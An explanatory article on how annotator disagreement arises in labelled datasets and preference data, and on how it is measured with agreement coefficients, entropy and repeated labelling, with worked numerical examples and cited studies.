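# How annotator disagreement and discarded examples shape training data and what models learn about hard cases

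## How labelled data is made and why annotators disagree

Much of machine learning depends on labelled data, which pairs each text, image or other item with the answer a model should learn to give. One or more annotators label each item. They are usually people, such as experts, students or paid crowdworkers, but models increasingly fill this role. One answer then goes into the dataset as the correct one, called the gold label. Developers train models on gold labels, and researchers score models against them.

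Annotators often give different labels to the same item. Whoever builds the dataset can then record the most common answer, ask someone else, discard the item or keep all the answers. That choice determines how much a model can learn about the cases on which people disagree.

### Three kinds of labelled data

In classification, annotators put each item into a category. For example, they might decide whether the comment "Only an idiot would vote for that man" is offensive. Some will label it offensive because of the insult, and others will consider it ordinary political talk.

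Natural language inference is a test of whether one sentence implies another. Annotators read "A woman is playing the violin in the park" and then "A woman is making music", and choose between entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. This pair is an entailment. If the second sentence were "A woman is giving a concert", the answer would depend on what counts as a concert.

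A preference pair is a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as preferred. For the prompt "How do vaccines work?", one response might be three plain sentences and the other a page on antibodies and memory cells. Annotators often record both which response they prefer and how strongly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, they used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". *Diverging Preferences* (2024) defines a diverging preference as a pair where annotators favour opposite responses and at least one of them has more than a slight preference.

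Preference pairs shape language models in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. They usually assume, following the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In the second stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the language model's original behaviour. People no longer judge each response. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that the reward model's preferences now control what the language model writes, even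 where they reproduce the annotators' preferences poorly.

Annotators disagreed often even in early work on preference training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers trained language models on people's choices of the best of four pieces of text. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. The labellers they hired agreed with them 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. Picking at random would give 25% agreement.

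### From raw items to a released dataset

A labelling project begins with choosing which items to label. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 73 used keyword searches to collect posts. These searches find slurs but miss abuse in coded language, such as antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often contain no slur. Annotators therefore never see such posts, which may well be the ones they would have disagreed about.

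The guidelines come next. They define the labels and give rules for borderline cases. Prescriptive guidelines ask every annotator to apply one definition, while descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own view. A single gold label suits a prescriptive project but defeats the purpose of a descriptive one. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends a pilot study on deliberately difficult items, after which the project managers revise the guidelines. Only 22% of the dataset papers with human annotators that it examined mentioned a pilot study. A revised rule can remove confusion, but it can also impose one answer to a question on which people really do differ, and the finished labels look the same in both cases.

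Recruitment can narrow the range of opinion before the main labelling starts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, researchers labelled a small sample themselves, measured how often each candidate agreed with them, and hired those who agreed most. This excludes careless workers, but also careful ones who disagree with the researchers.

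The annotators then label the items, and the number of annotators per item limits how much disagreement is visible. In 13 of the hate-speech datasets, each item had a single annotator at some stage, so no disagreement could appear at that stage. Preference projects often collect more labels per item. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators for each pair.

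When an example has several labels, most projects reduce them to one, most often by taking the label that most annotators chose. Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that used a simple majority rule, 27 that brought in additional annotators and eight that held meetings. Among the papers in Klie and colleagues' survey to which the question applied, 34% reported majority voting and 46% did not make their method clear. Discussion can remove disagreement from the labels as thoroughly as a vote. For the Chinese preference data in *Cheems* (2025), annotators who disagreed tried to reach agreement through discussion, using the guidelines "rather than personal judgment". They passed cases they could not resolve up a chain that ended with the algorithm's developers.

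Researchers very rarely keep annotators' disagreement in the data. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from natural language processing (NLP) papers published between 2018 and 2025. Only 14 of the tasks, about 0.5%, kept the labels as a distribution. For roughly three quarters of the tasks, the papers described no way of resolving disagreement, but this includes tasks in which only one person annotated each item, so there was nothing to resolve.

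Some projects also apply an agreement filter, which removes items whose annotators agree less than a set amount. Nine hate-speech datasets discarded disputed items, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset of rated responses for training reward models, filtered both annotations and samples. It collected up to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and then removed samples where even those three differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. The last step removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, the vendor and the research team excluded about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which applied a similar rule, suggests that ratings may differ widely because the task was too subjective or because the annotators missed something important, but its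 filter removes both kinds of sample without distinguishing between them.

A model can also filter the data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers trained one reward model on pairs that people had verified. They then kept pairs from a much larger pool if the existing label matched that model's preference and also that of either a panel of language models or their best current reward model. About five million pairs passed this filter without human review.

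In the last step, researchers release the dataset, often with only the aggregated label for each example. Later users then cannot tell a comment whose annotators split three to two from one on which all five agreed. This practice limited the analysis in *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarisation among annotators.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements come from annotation errors, such as overlooking the word "not" or clicking the wrong button, which the annotator would correct on a second look. But people also change their answers for other reasons. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites work in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small,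 and a changed answer need not be a mistake, since someone torn between two good responses may choose differently on different days.

Annotators also disagree because they lack context. They usually see a post without its thread or author, so they may not be able to tell whether a word is an insult from a stranger or a joke between friends. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which annotators judged posts differently once they knew the writer's probable race or dialect.

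Annotators also disagree when wording is ambiguous. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich". Most annotators labelled its sentiment negative and a minority neutral. A reader cannot tell from the words alone whether it is a complaint about the service or a plain report of what happened.

When guidelines are unclear, annotators disagree even about things they can see. In one image-labelling study that Fleisig and colleagues cite, annotators differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird, which one more line in the instructions would settle. The framing of the question also affects their answers. Annotators are less willing to say that an outfit breaks a dress code than to say that it has the features the code forbids, presumably because the first answer could get someone into trouble.

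Finally, annotators bring different values and backgrounds. Liu and Roth summarise a study in which conservative annotators were less likely to flag anti-Black slurs and more likely to mark African American English as offensive. Demographic categories don't seem to explain most disagreement, however. Fleisig and colleagues report that gender, age, education and sexual orientation each predicted disagreement poorly on its own in a hate-speech task. Annotators' social media use and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem were much more useful predictors.

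Disagreement within a single dataset can have several sources. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed and sorted their own disagreements. Their answers had matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different but equally correct answers as matches, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that the annotators read the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid.

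*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates reducible disagreement, which shrinks as annotators get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which remains however much help they get.

### Noise or variation

The older practice treats all disagreement as reducible. Majority voting assumes, as Klie and colleagues put it, that annotators are equally skilled and err uniformly at random. Where that holds, voting works very well. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. More elaborate methods, beginning with one by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight the votes accordingly, but they still estimate a single hidden true label for each item.

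Now suppose that, after careful thought, 60% of people would call a comment offensive and 40% would not. Collecting more votes only makes it more certain that the majority will choose "offensive". The gold label then leaves out the view of the other 40%, even though they made no mistake.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the name "human label variation" for differences of this second sort, where more than one label is plausible. Plank prefers it to "disagreement", which suggests that two views cannot both hold, and keeps "error" for things like lapses of attention. It is fair to assume a single true answer when asking whether "learn" is a verb, but not when deciding whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to "Everything ok?" The problem also extends beyond matters of taste. Plank cites a study of natural language inference that found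 plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Plank's larger complaint is that researchers assume a single truth at every stage. They build datasets with one answer per item, train models towards that answer and then test them against it, so the test cannot reveal what the training data left out. The remedy starts with releasing each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data.

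This is a position paper, and Plank grants that separating errors from variation remains an open problem. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) offers evidence, though, that disputed labels are more than noise. It found that comments with low agreement still gave a useful signal for training classifiers of offensive language, which random labels could not do. The researchers accept that in a task such as tagging parts of speech, disagreement more likely comes from unclear guidelines, and that adjudication can usually reconcile it. How much of the disagreement in a dataset is worth keeping therefore depends on the task.

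### Hard to label, hard to learn, rare

People call an example "hard" or "difficult" for at least three reasons, and the reasons come apart.

An item is hard to label when careful annotators would often differ on it. The comment about the idiot voter is an example, even though political insults are common in social media posts and a model can easily learn which label the majority tends to give them. Annotators can also agree on a hard item by chance. If three annotators are drawn at random from a population split 60 to 40 on an item, all three will agree 28% of the time, and the item will look clear in the dataset.

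An item is hard to learn when people agree on its label but a model still gets it wrong. For example, people agree that the restaurant review "The food was good, not bad" is favourable and "The food was bad, not good" is unfavourable, and phrases like these are common. But a classifier that only counts words must give both reviews the same score because they contain the same words, so it will get one of them wrong however many examples it trains on. A model that takes account of word order can distinguish them, so whether an item is hard to learn depends on both the item and the model.

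A rare item has few others like it in the data. "This harpsichord is wonderful" may be the only harpsichord review among a million reviews of phones and kettles. Every annotator will label it positive, and so will nearly any model, because the word "wonderful" is enough to show the sentiment.

The remedies also differ: collecting more examples helps with rarity, and a better model helps with what is hard to learn, but neither can produce a single right answer where people hold different defensible views. The properties are easy to confuse because developers often see only that a model's output differs from the gold label. Liu and Roth describe research in which models trained on single gold labels did worse, and were less confident, on items with high annotator disagreement, which made these items look mislabelled or hard to learn. A filter like the one for Skywork-Reward-V2, which keeps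 a pair only if models' judgements match its label, can therefore discard mislabelled pairs, pairs that divide people and clear cases the models haven't learned, without distinguishing between them.

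## Measuring disagreement across a dataset and on a single item

Researchers use an agreement coefficient to summarize disagreement across a whole dataset in one number, and vote shares or entropy to measure it on a single item. A dataset with a reasonably high coefficient may still contain many items on which annotators split evenly.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. If they match on 92 of 100 comments, it is 0.92. Some of those matches happen by chance, and the rate of chance agreement varies between projects. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people choosing at random between two labels match half the time, but only a third of the time with three labels. A very common label also raises chance agreement. If two annotators each label 95% of utterances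 "statement" and the rest "request" at random, they will match on about 90.5%.

Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the raw agreement. E is the agreement expected if both annotators used each label as often as they did but assigned the labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

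Suppose two annotators label 100 comments from a mostly harmless forum. They agree that 2 are toxic and 90 are not, and they split on the other 8, each calling 4 of them toxic. Each annotator has called 6 comments toxic and 94 not toxic. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both say "toxic" 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the time and both say "not toxic" 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the time, so E is about 0.887. If they then label 100 comments from a much nastier forum, they might agree on 46 toxic comments and 46 harmless ones and again split evenly on 8. Each would have used each label 50 times, so E would be 0.5.

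| Forum | Both "toxic" | Both "not toxic" | Split each way | A | E | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless | 2 | 90 | 4 and 4 | 0.92 | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Evenly mixed | 46 | 46 | 4 and 4 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The annotators disagree on eight comments in each forum, but the harmless forum has very few toxic comments. Each annotator found six there, and the other agreed on only two of them. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of those labels that the other annotator confirms, here a third. They think the low score is fair, because reliable annotators must be able to tell the categories apart. An annotator who marked every comment "not toxic" without reading it would agree with a colleague who found six toxic ones on 94% of comments, more than the 92% these two annotators reached, but kappa would be 0.

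The low score doesn't mean that most of the labels are wrong, as Artstein and Poesio also note. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as more stable when one label dominates. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.91 for the harmless forum. Kappa is 0.29 for the same 100 comments, so readers need to see the four counts as well. They also need a confidence interval, which James recommends for every coefficient. A standard 95% interval for kappa runs from about −0.07 to 0.65 in the harmless forum and from 0.73 to 0.95 in the mixed one. The harmless forum has so few toxic comments that there is little evidence of whether the annotators can recognise toxicity.

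### More annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It uses the same formula, but A is now an average over items of the share of annotator pairs who agree. If m people label an item and nₖ of them choose label k, that share is

Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (m(m − 1))

When five annotators split three to two, three of the ten pairs agree on one label and one pair agrees on the other, so the share of pairs that agree is 0.4. E is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. Every item needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different items.

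A rare label can lower Fleiss's kappa too. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models label 1,139 answers to legal questions. On faithfulness, meaning whether the supplied documents support the answer, pairs of models agreed 84.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.379. The researchers point out that 86% of the answers were labelled "fully supported", which raised expected agreement to 74.7%. That explains only part of the low kappa, because expected agreement was also 74.7% for whether the answers were correct, yet raw agreement there was 94.2% and kappa was 0.771. The models disagreed more about faithfulness, and the high expected agreement turned a gap of ten percentage points in raw agreement into a gap of 0.39 in kappa.

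Krippendorff's alpha handles missing labels and ordered scales. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two labels on the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn from anywhere in the dataset. The calculation uses whatever pairs of labels exist, so annotators can skip items, but an item with only one label contributes nothing. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't, and alpha then nearly equals Fleiss's kappa. For ratings, it is often the squared difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 have a distance of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 have a distance of 16.

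The choice of distance can change how reliable the same ratings appear. Suppose an annotator rates five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One colleague rates them 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, swapping two neighbouring scores. Another rates them 5, 2, 3, 4 and 1, swapping the best response with the worst. Each colleague matches the first annotator on three of the five responses, so Cohen's kappa is 0.5 for both. Alpha with squared differences is 0.91 for the first colleague and −0.44 for the second. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that this matters for rubrics, because most of those for evaluating AI agents use an ordered scale. With an unweighted kappa, safety ratings one point apart look as unreliable as ratings four points apart.

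| Measure | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses only items both labelled | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Only in its weighted form |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more | No, needs equal numbers per item | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |

### What one coefficient hides

Suppose two datasets each contain 100 comments, and ten annotators label every comment "toxic" or "not toxic". In the first dataset, every vote is nine to one. In the second, the annotators are unanimous on 64 comments and split five to five on the other 36. The average share of agreeing pairs is 0.8 in both. If each dataset also has equal numbers of "toxic" and "not toxic" votes overall, Fleiss's kappa is 0.6 in both. But careless clicks could explain all the lone dissents in the first dataset, and almost certainly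 don't explain the 36 even splits in the second. A rule that dropped every comment with less than 80% agreement would keep all of the first dataset and remove 36 comments from the second.

Fleiss's kappa also does not show which annotators disagree, because it uses only the number of votes for each label. The five who call each of those 36 comments "toxic" might vary from comment to comment, or they might always be the five annotators under thirty, and kappa would be the same.

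Cohen's kappa takes account of how often each annotator uses each label, so a consistent difference between annotators can raise it. In the harmless forum, the annotators disagreed on eight comments, with each calling four of them toxic. If one annotator had called all eight toxic, the two would have differed consistently in how they apply the label, but kappa would have been slightly higher, at 0.31 instead of 0.29, because annotators with different habits are expected to agree less often by chance. Artstein and Poesio therefore prefer coefficients that pool all the annotators' labels, such as alpha, for judging whether a labelling procedure would give the same results with other people. They add that the two approaches usually give similar values in practice.

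High overall agreement can also come mostly from the easy part of a dataset. Franzone and colleagues turned one model's labels into 1,220 preference pairs, then checked whether the other models' labels favoured the same response in each pair. Overall, they did in 91.7% of pairs. But 957 of the pairs depended only on whether a response attempted an answer or declined, and agreement on those was 99.8%. If both percentages are based on the same pairs, agreement on the other 263 was only about 62%. Those pairs depended on faithfulness, correctness and completeness, which require legal judgement.

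Researchers can detect much of this with simple breakdowns, such as calculating agreement for each label separately or leaving out one annotator at a time to see whether the coefficient jumps. James also recommends reporting how widely the labels vary on each item and looking for systematic differences between subgroups.

### Why a coefficient of 0.8 is no guarantee

Researchers in computational linguistics have long accepted agreement scores of 0.8 or above and tolerated scores from 0.67 to 0.8. These thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, a field in which people categorise texts by hand and then test whether two of the resulting variables are related. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) asked whether the thresholds make sense for data used to train a model.

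They needed to know the true labels, so they simulated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, and then corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator. By varying the number of errors, they produced 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and once against the true ones.

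When the errors were random, the network performed well even at low values of kappa. Random errors contain no pattern to learn, so it learned the real relationship between feature and label. Its accuracy was higher than the ordinary test showed, because it was sometimes right where the test label was wrong.

The results changed when the imaginary annotator overused one label. The network learned to overuse the same label, which raised its score on the ordinary test. Where the feature predicted the true label very strongly, the test overstated accuracy only when kappa was below about 0.55. Where the relationship was moderate or strong, the test overstated accuracy even at kappa values that researchers in the field consider tolerable, and where it was weak, this could happen even above 0.8. Overusing a label is a realistic mistake. Reidsma and Carletta give the example of "Yeah" in a conversation,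 which can signal agreement or only that someone is listening, and an annotator may habitually choose one of the two.

They suggest a check that uses only the disputed items. If two annotators' errors are random, knowing which label one chose should not help predict the other's. A clear association suggests a pattern that a model could learn, but the lack of one proves little, especially in a small sample. The check can't work with only two labels, because one annotator's choice on a disputed item then determines the other's. In that case, it is better to count how many of the disagreements go in each direction.

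The simulation is small and artificial, but its main lesson doesn't depend on the details. A coefficient measures how much annotators disagree, while the effect on a model depends heavily on the form of the disagreement. Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement is a poor guide to whether a model can learn from data, but reply that this was never the purpose of measuring it. A model can learn a meaningless pattern, and agreement between independent annotators is some evidence that the labels describe something real. Neither side of this exchange covers every kind of disagreement, since each item in the simulation has one true label. Where several labels are defensible, a network that ignores the annotators' differences has learned the more popular view rather than the truth.

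### Disagreement on a single item

The plainest description of a single item is its vote shares, such as 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive". Entropy turns the shares into one number:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of votes for label k, and entropy is measured in bits. A unanimous item has an entropy of 0. An even split gives the maximum, which rises with the number of labels, from 1 bit for two labels to 1.58 for three. With five annotators, a four-to-one vote gives 0.72 bits and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97.

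Entropy does not measure how far apart ratings are. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 have the same entropy, 0.97 bits, as ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, although the first group of annotators differs slightly about a good response and the second disagrees strongly. For ratings and graded preferences, variance is more informative.

Vote shares describe the people who happened to label an item, usually a small group. If 70% of all suitable annotators would call a comment offensive, five annotators drawn at random will be unanimous 17% of the time, and three will be unanimous 37% of the time. In about 16% of groups of five, the majority will call the comment not offensive.

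Chance can also make a clear item look disputed. If 95% of people would give a comment the same label, at least one of five annotators will dissent 23% of the time. In a dataset with 800 comments like that and 200 on which people divide 70 to 30, each labeled by five annotators, about 347 comments will be disputed. About 181 of those, slightly more than half, will be clear comments. Meanwhile, about 34 of the 200 divisive comments will look unanimous. Whether annotators disagree on an item is therefore a rather poor guide to whether it is hard to label.

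Small panels also make a dataset look less ambiguous than it is. If annotators split 70 to 30 on an item, its true entropy is 0.88 bits, but the average entropy measured from five labels is 0.71 bits, and from three labels it is 0.58. Two datasets with the same kind of comments can therefore show different levels of entropy because one project collected more labels per comment.

### How many labels an item needs

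The typical error in an item's vote share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of annotators, so halving the error takes four times as many annotators. If the true share is 70%, the error is about 20 percentage points with five annotators, 10 with twenty and 5 with a hundred.

Two labels per item are enough to estimate the average disagreement in a dataset if it has many items. If annotators split 70 to 30 on an item, two chosen at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. One pair of labels gives almost no information about a single item, but the errors average out over thousands of items. Identifying which items are contested takes far more labels per item.

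Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this with ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 natural language inference items that each have 100 labels. Kohli trained models on the vote shares from random subsets of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 annotators. About ten annotators gave most of the benefit of a hundred for matching the full distribution of votes. The models kept getting better at ranking items by how much people disagreed until somewhere between 20 and 50 annotators. Kohli explains that a few annotators are enough to estimate the share of the most popular label, which dominates the match to the distribution, but the ranking also depends on the shares of the less popular labels, which take more annotators to estimate. The exact numbers are specific to this task and these models, but most benchmarks collect only three to five labels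 per item.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* examined a different question, whether polarised votes split along the lines of annotator groups, and arrived at a similar number. Its estimates improved quickly at first, but only marginally beyond 20 annotators per item. Some uncertainty remained however many annotators there were.

Collecting twenty labels per item is expensive. A budget of 10,000 labels would cover 500 items at that rate, or 5,000 items with two labels each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, for some kinds of two-way comparison, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones. One compromise is to collect a few labels for most items and twenty or more for a random sample. The sample then shows how much real disagreement is missed with only a few labels, but not which items outside the sample are contested.

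### Asking the same annotator twice

All of these measures compare different people's answers, but researchers can also give the same person the same item again after a delay. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported such a comparison. In most of those that gave enough detail, annotators saw the item again in the same session and may have remembered their first answer. Two of the papers varied the delay, and both found that annotators were less consistent after longer delays.

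Abercrombie and colleagues propose interpreting agreement between annotators together with each annotator's consistency over time. If annotators disagree with one another but each gives the same answers again, they probably hold different and stable views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is careless. Agreement between annotators who each change their answers should be rare, and might mean that they share a systematic error or that opinion shifted between the two rounds. This hypothesis is sensible, but the 2023 paper only sets out an experiment to test it and reports no results.

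*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides a rare measurement of self-agreement on preference judgments, the 68% same-side agreement after three days mentioned earlier. The study could not measure agreement between annotators because the responses drew on each participant's personal details, and only that participant could judge them properly.

Suppose a participant has a usual favourite in each pair and picks it with probability p each time. Ignoring ties, the participant's two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals the observed 68% when p is 0.8. Even a perfect model of these participants' tastes would then predict only about 80% of their individual choices. This estimate is rough, because with 75 comparisons the 95% interval for the agreement is about 57% to 78%, and it should be wider since the comparisons came from only ten people.

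Participants who had first called a response "much better" chose the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless took it as a reason to leave out the slight preferences and tested their reward model on the 291 pairs with a strong preference.

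## Telling annotators' mistakes from legitimate differences

Suppose four annotators label a comment "not offensive" and a fifth labels it "offensive". The fifth may have clicked the wrong button, or may have noticed an insult that many other readers would object to. If everyone would call the comment harmless on reflection but each annotator mislabels it by accident 5% of the time, five annotators will split four to one about 20% of the time. If nobody makes a mistake but one person in five finds the comment offensive, they will split that way about 41% of the time. A four-to-one vote is common under either explanation, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

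### Collecting many more labels

As a project collects more labels, few other people should choose a dissenting label that was a slip, while one that reflects a view some people really hold should settle at a stable share. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on natural language inference in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They removed annotators whose answers bore unusually little relation to other people's, and those with too few usable answers, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

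Ratings should form a single bell curve if people share one judgment and differ only through random error, and two humps if they hold two different judgments. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture with no fixed number of curves. They checked which model better predicted the ten ratings.

For most pairs, one curve was enough. For 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the mixture used extra curves, it generally predicted the unseen ratings better than a single curve did. For instance, people were divided over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. A cluster of ratings caused by a few careless answers would be unlikely to reappear in other people's ratings, so these divisions are more than random noise. But a misreading shared by many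 people would also reappear, so the test can't establish that both sides are right.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether annotators would agree more when given more context. The variance of the ratings instead rose, from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 for a full paragraph. In one example, people agreed that "boating" may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that picnicking was ruled out, while others didn't. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

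Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI, the collection with 100 labels per item that Kohli later used. For its inference items, they chose examples from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which the original five annotators had split three to two. They tested new annotators on items where more than 95% of people gave the same answer, because screening them by how often they agreed with others would have removed the disagreement the study was meant to measure. About 40% of applicants failed this entry test, and about one in ten of the later items was a hidden check.

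With 100 labels, disagreement nearly vanished on some items and persisted on others:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Original five labels | New hundred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| Someone sees Adrin cocking two pistols | Adrin is preparing to fire | 2 entailment, 3 neutral | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |
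| A person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. The remaining splits hardly changed when a separate group of annotators gave another 100 labels to each item in a sample. On a scale where 0 means identical vote shares and 1 means no overlap, the average distance between the two groups was about 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI.

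Small minorities are still hard to interpret. Annotators in this project labeled about 92% of the clear items correctly, so careless mistakes alone could produce about eight dissenting labels in a hundred. The seven people who thought the woman with headphones was listening to music might all have been careless, or they might have thought it was the natural conclusion. Careless mistakes could not plausibly explain the even split over the parachute.

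### Asking for reasons and a second look

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to identify their own mistakes. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, and they labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI. In the first round, they gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 reasons in total. At least a month later, the same four saw all the reasons for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label and did not have to agree. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it to that item still accepted their own reason.

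The annotators had given 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and 129 of them (14.7%) were errors by this definition. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. The second look therefore removed some of the disagreement, but much of it remained.

One item shows how the method works. The first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives only a low price and no maximum, and all four later accepted this reasoning. Another chose entailment for a reason that all four later rejected. The fourth chose contradiction because the text says cents, not dollars. This label counts as an error because the annotator who chose it later rejected the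 reason, even though two of the others thought it made sense.

Annotators read their colleagues' reasons before judging their own, which may help them notice a mistake. But it may also lead them to abandon a defensible reading because the alternative is better argued or more popular. Hiding their colleagues' names reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of error on the same data. When an error was a departure from the consensus label, the odds of one were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When an error was a label that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. The researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items, so the ninefold figure is partly circular. Even so, a project that treats departures from consensus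 as mistakes will find them far more often on ambiguous items, where annotators were more likely to stand by their answers.

Removing the withdrawn labels also did not help models predict a larger group's votes. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) trained two small language models on the VariErr labels and compared their predictions with the 100-person vote shares on other ChaosNLI items. The gap, measured by KL divergence (0 is a perfect match), was about 0.17 with all the original labels and about 0.25 without the withdrawn ones. This may be because each item had few labels, so removing any made the training target more one-sided while the larger group was still divided. The larger group's votes also include mistakes, so a closer match to them does not necessarily mean cleaner labels.

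Repeated ratings can also show that an annotator had no settled opinion. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) found 44 cases where the same annotator scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 57% of the cases the annotator probably had no real preference.

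Annotators can each answer consistently and still interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and their disagreement will look like a stable difference in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups interpret them differently. If interpretations differ, the project should rewrite the question.

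### Estimating true labels and error rates together

Many projects have only the votes, with no reasons and no second round. They can use the Dawid-Skene model, the 1979 method mentioned earlier, which estimates each annotator's reliability from patterns of agreement across the whole dataset. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes its original purpose, which was to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. Researchers still use it, sometimes with models as the annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine the answers of two language models, with 400 human labels to set the starting estimates.

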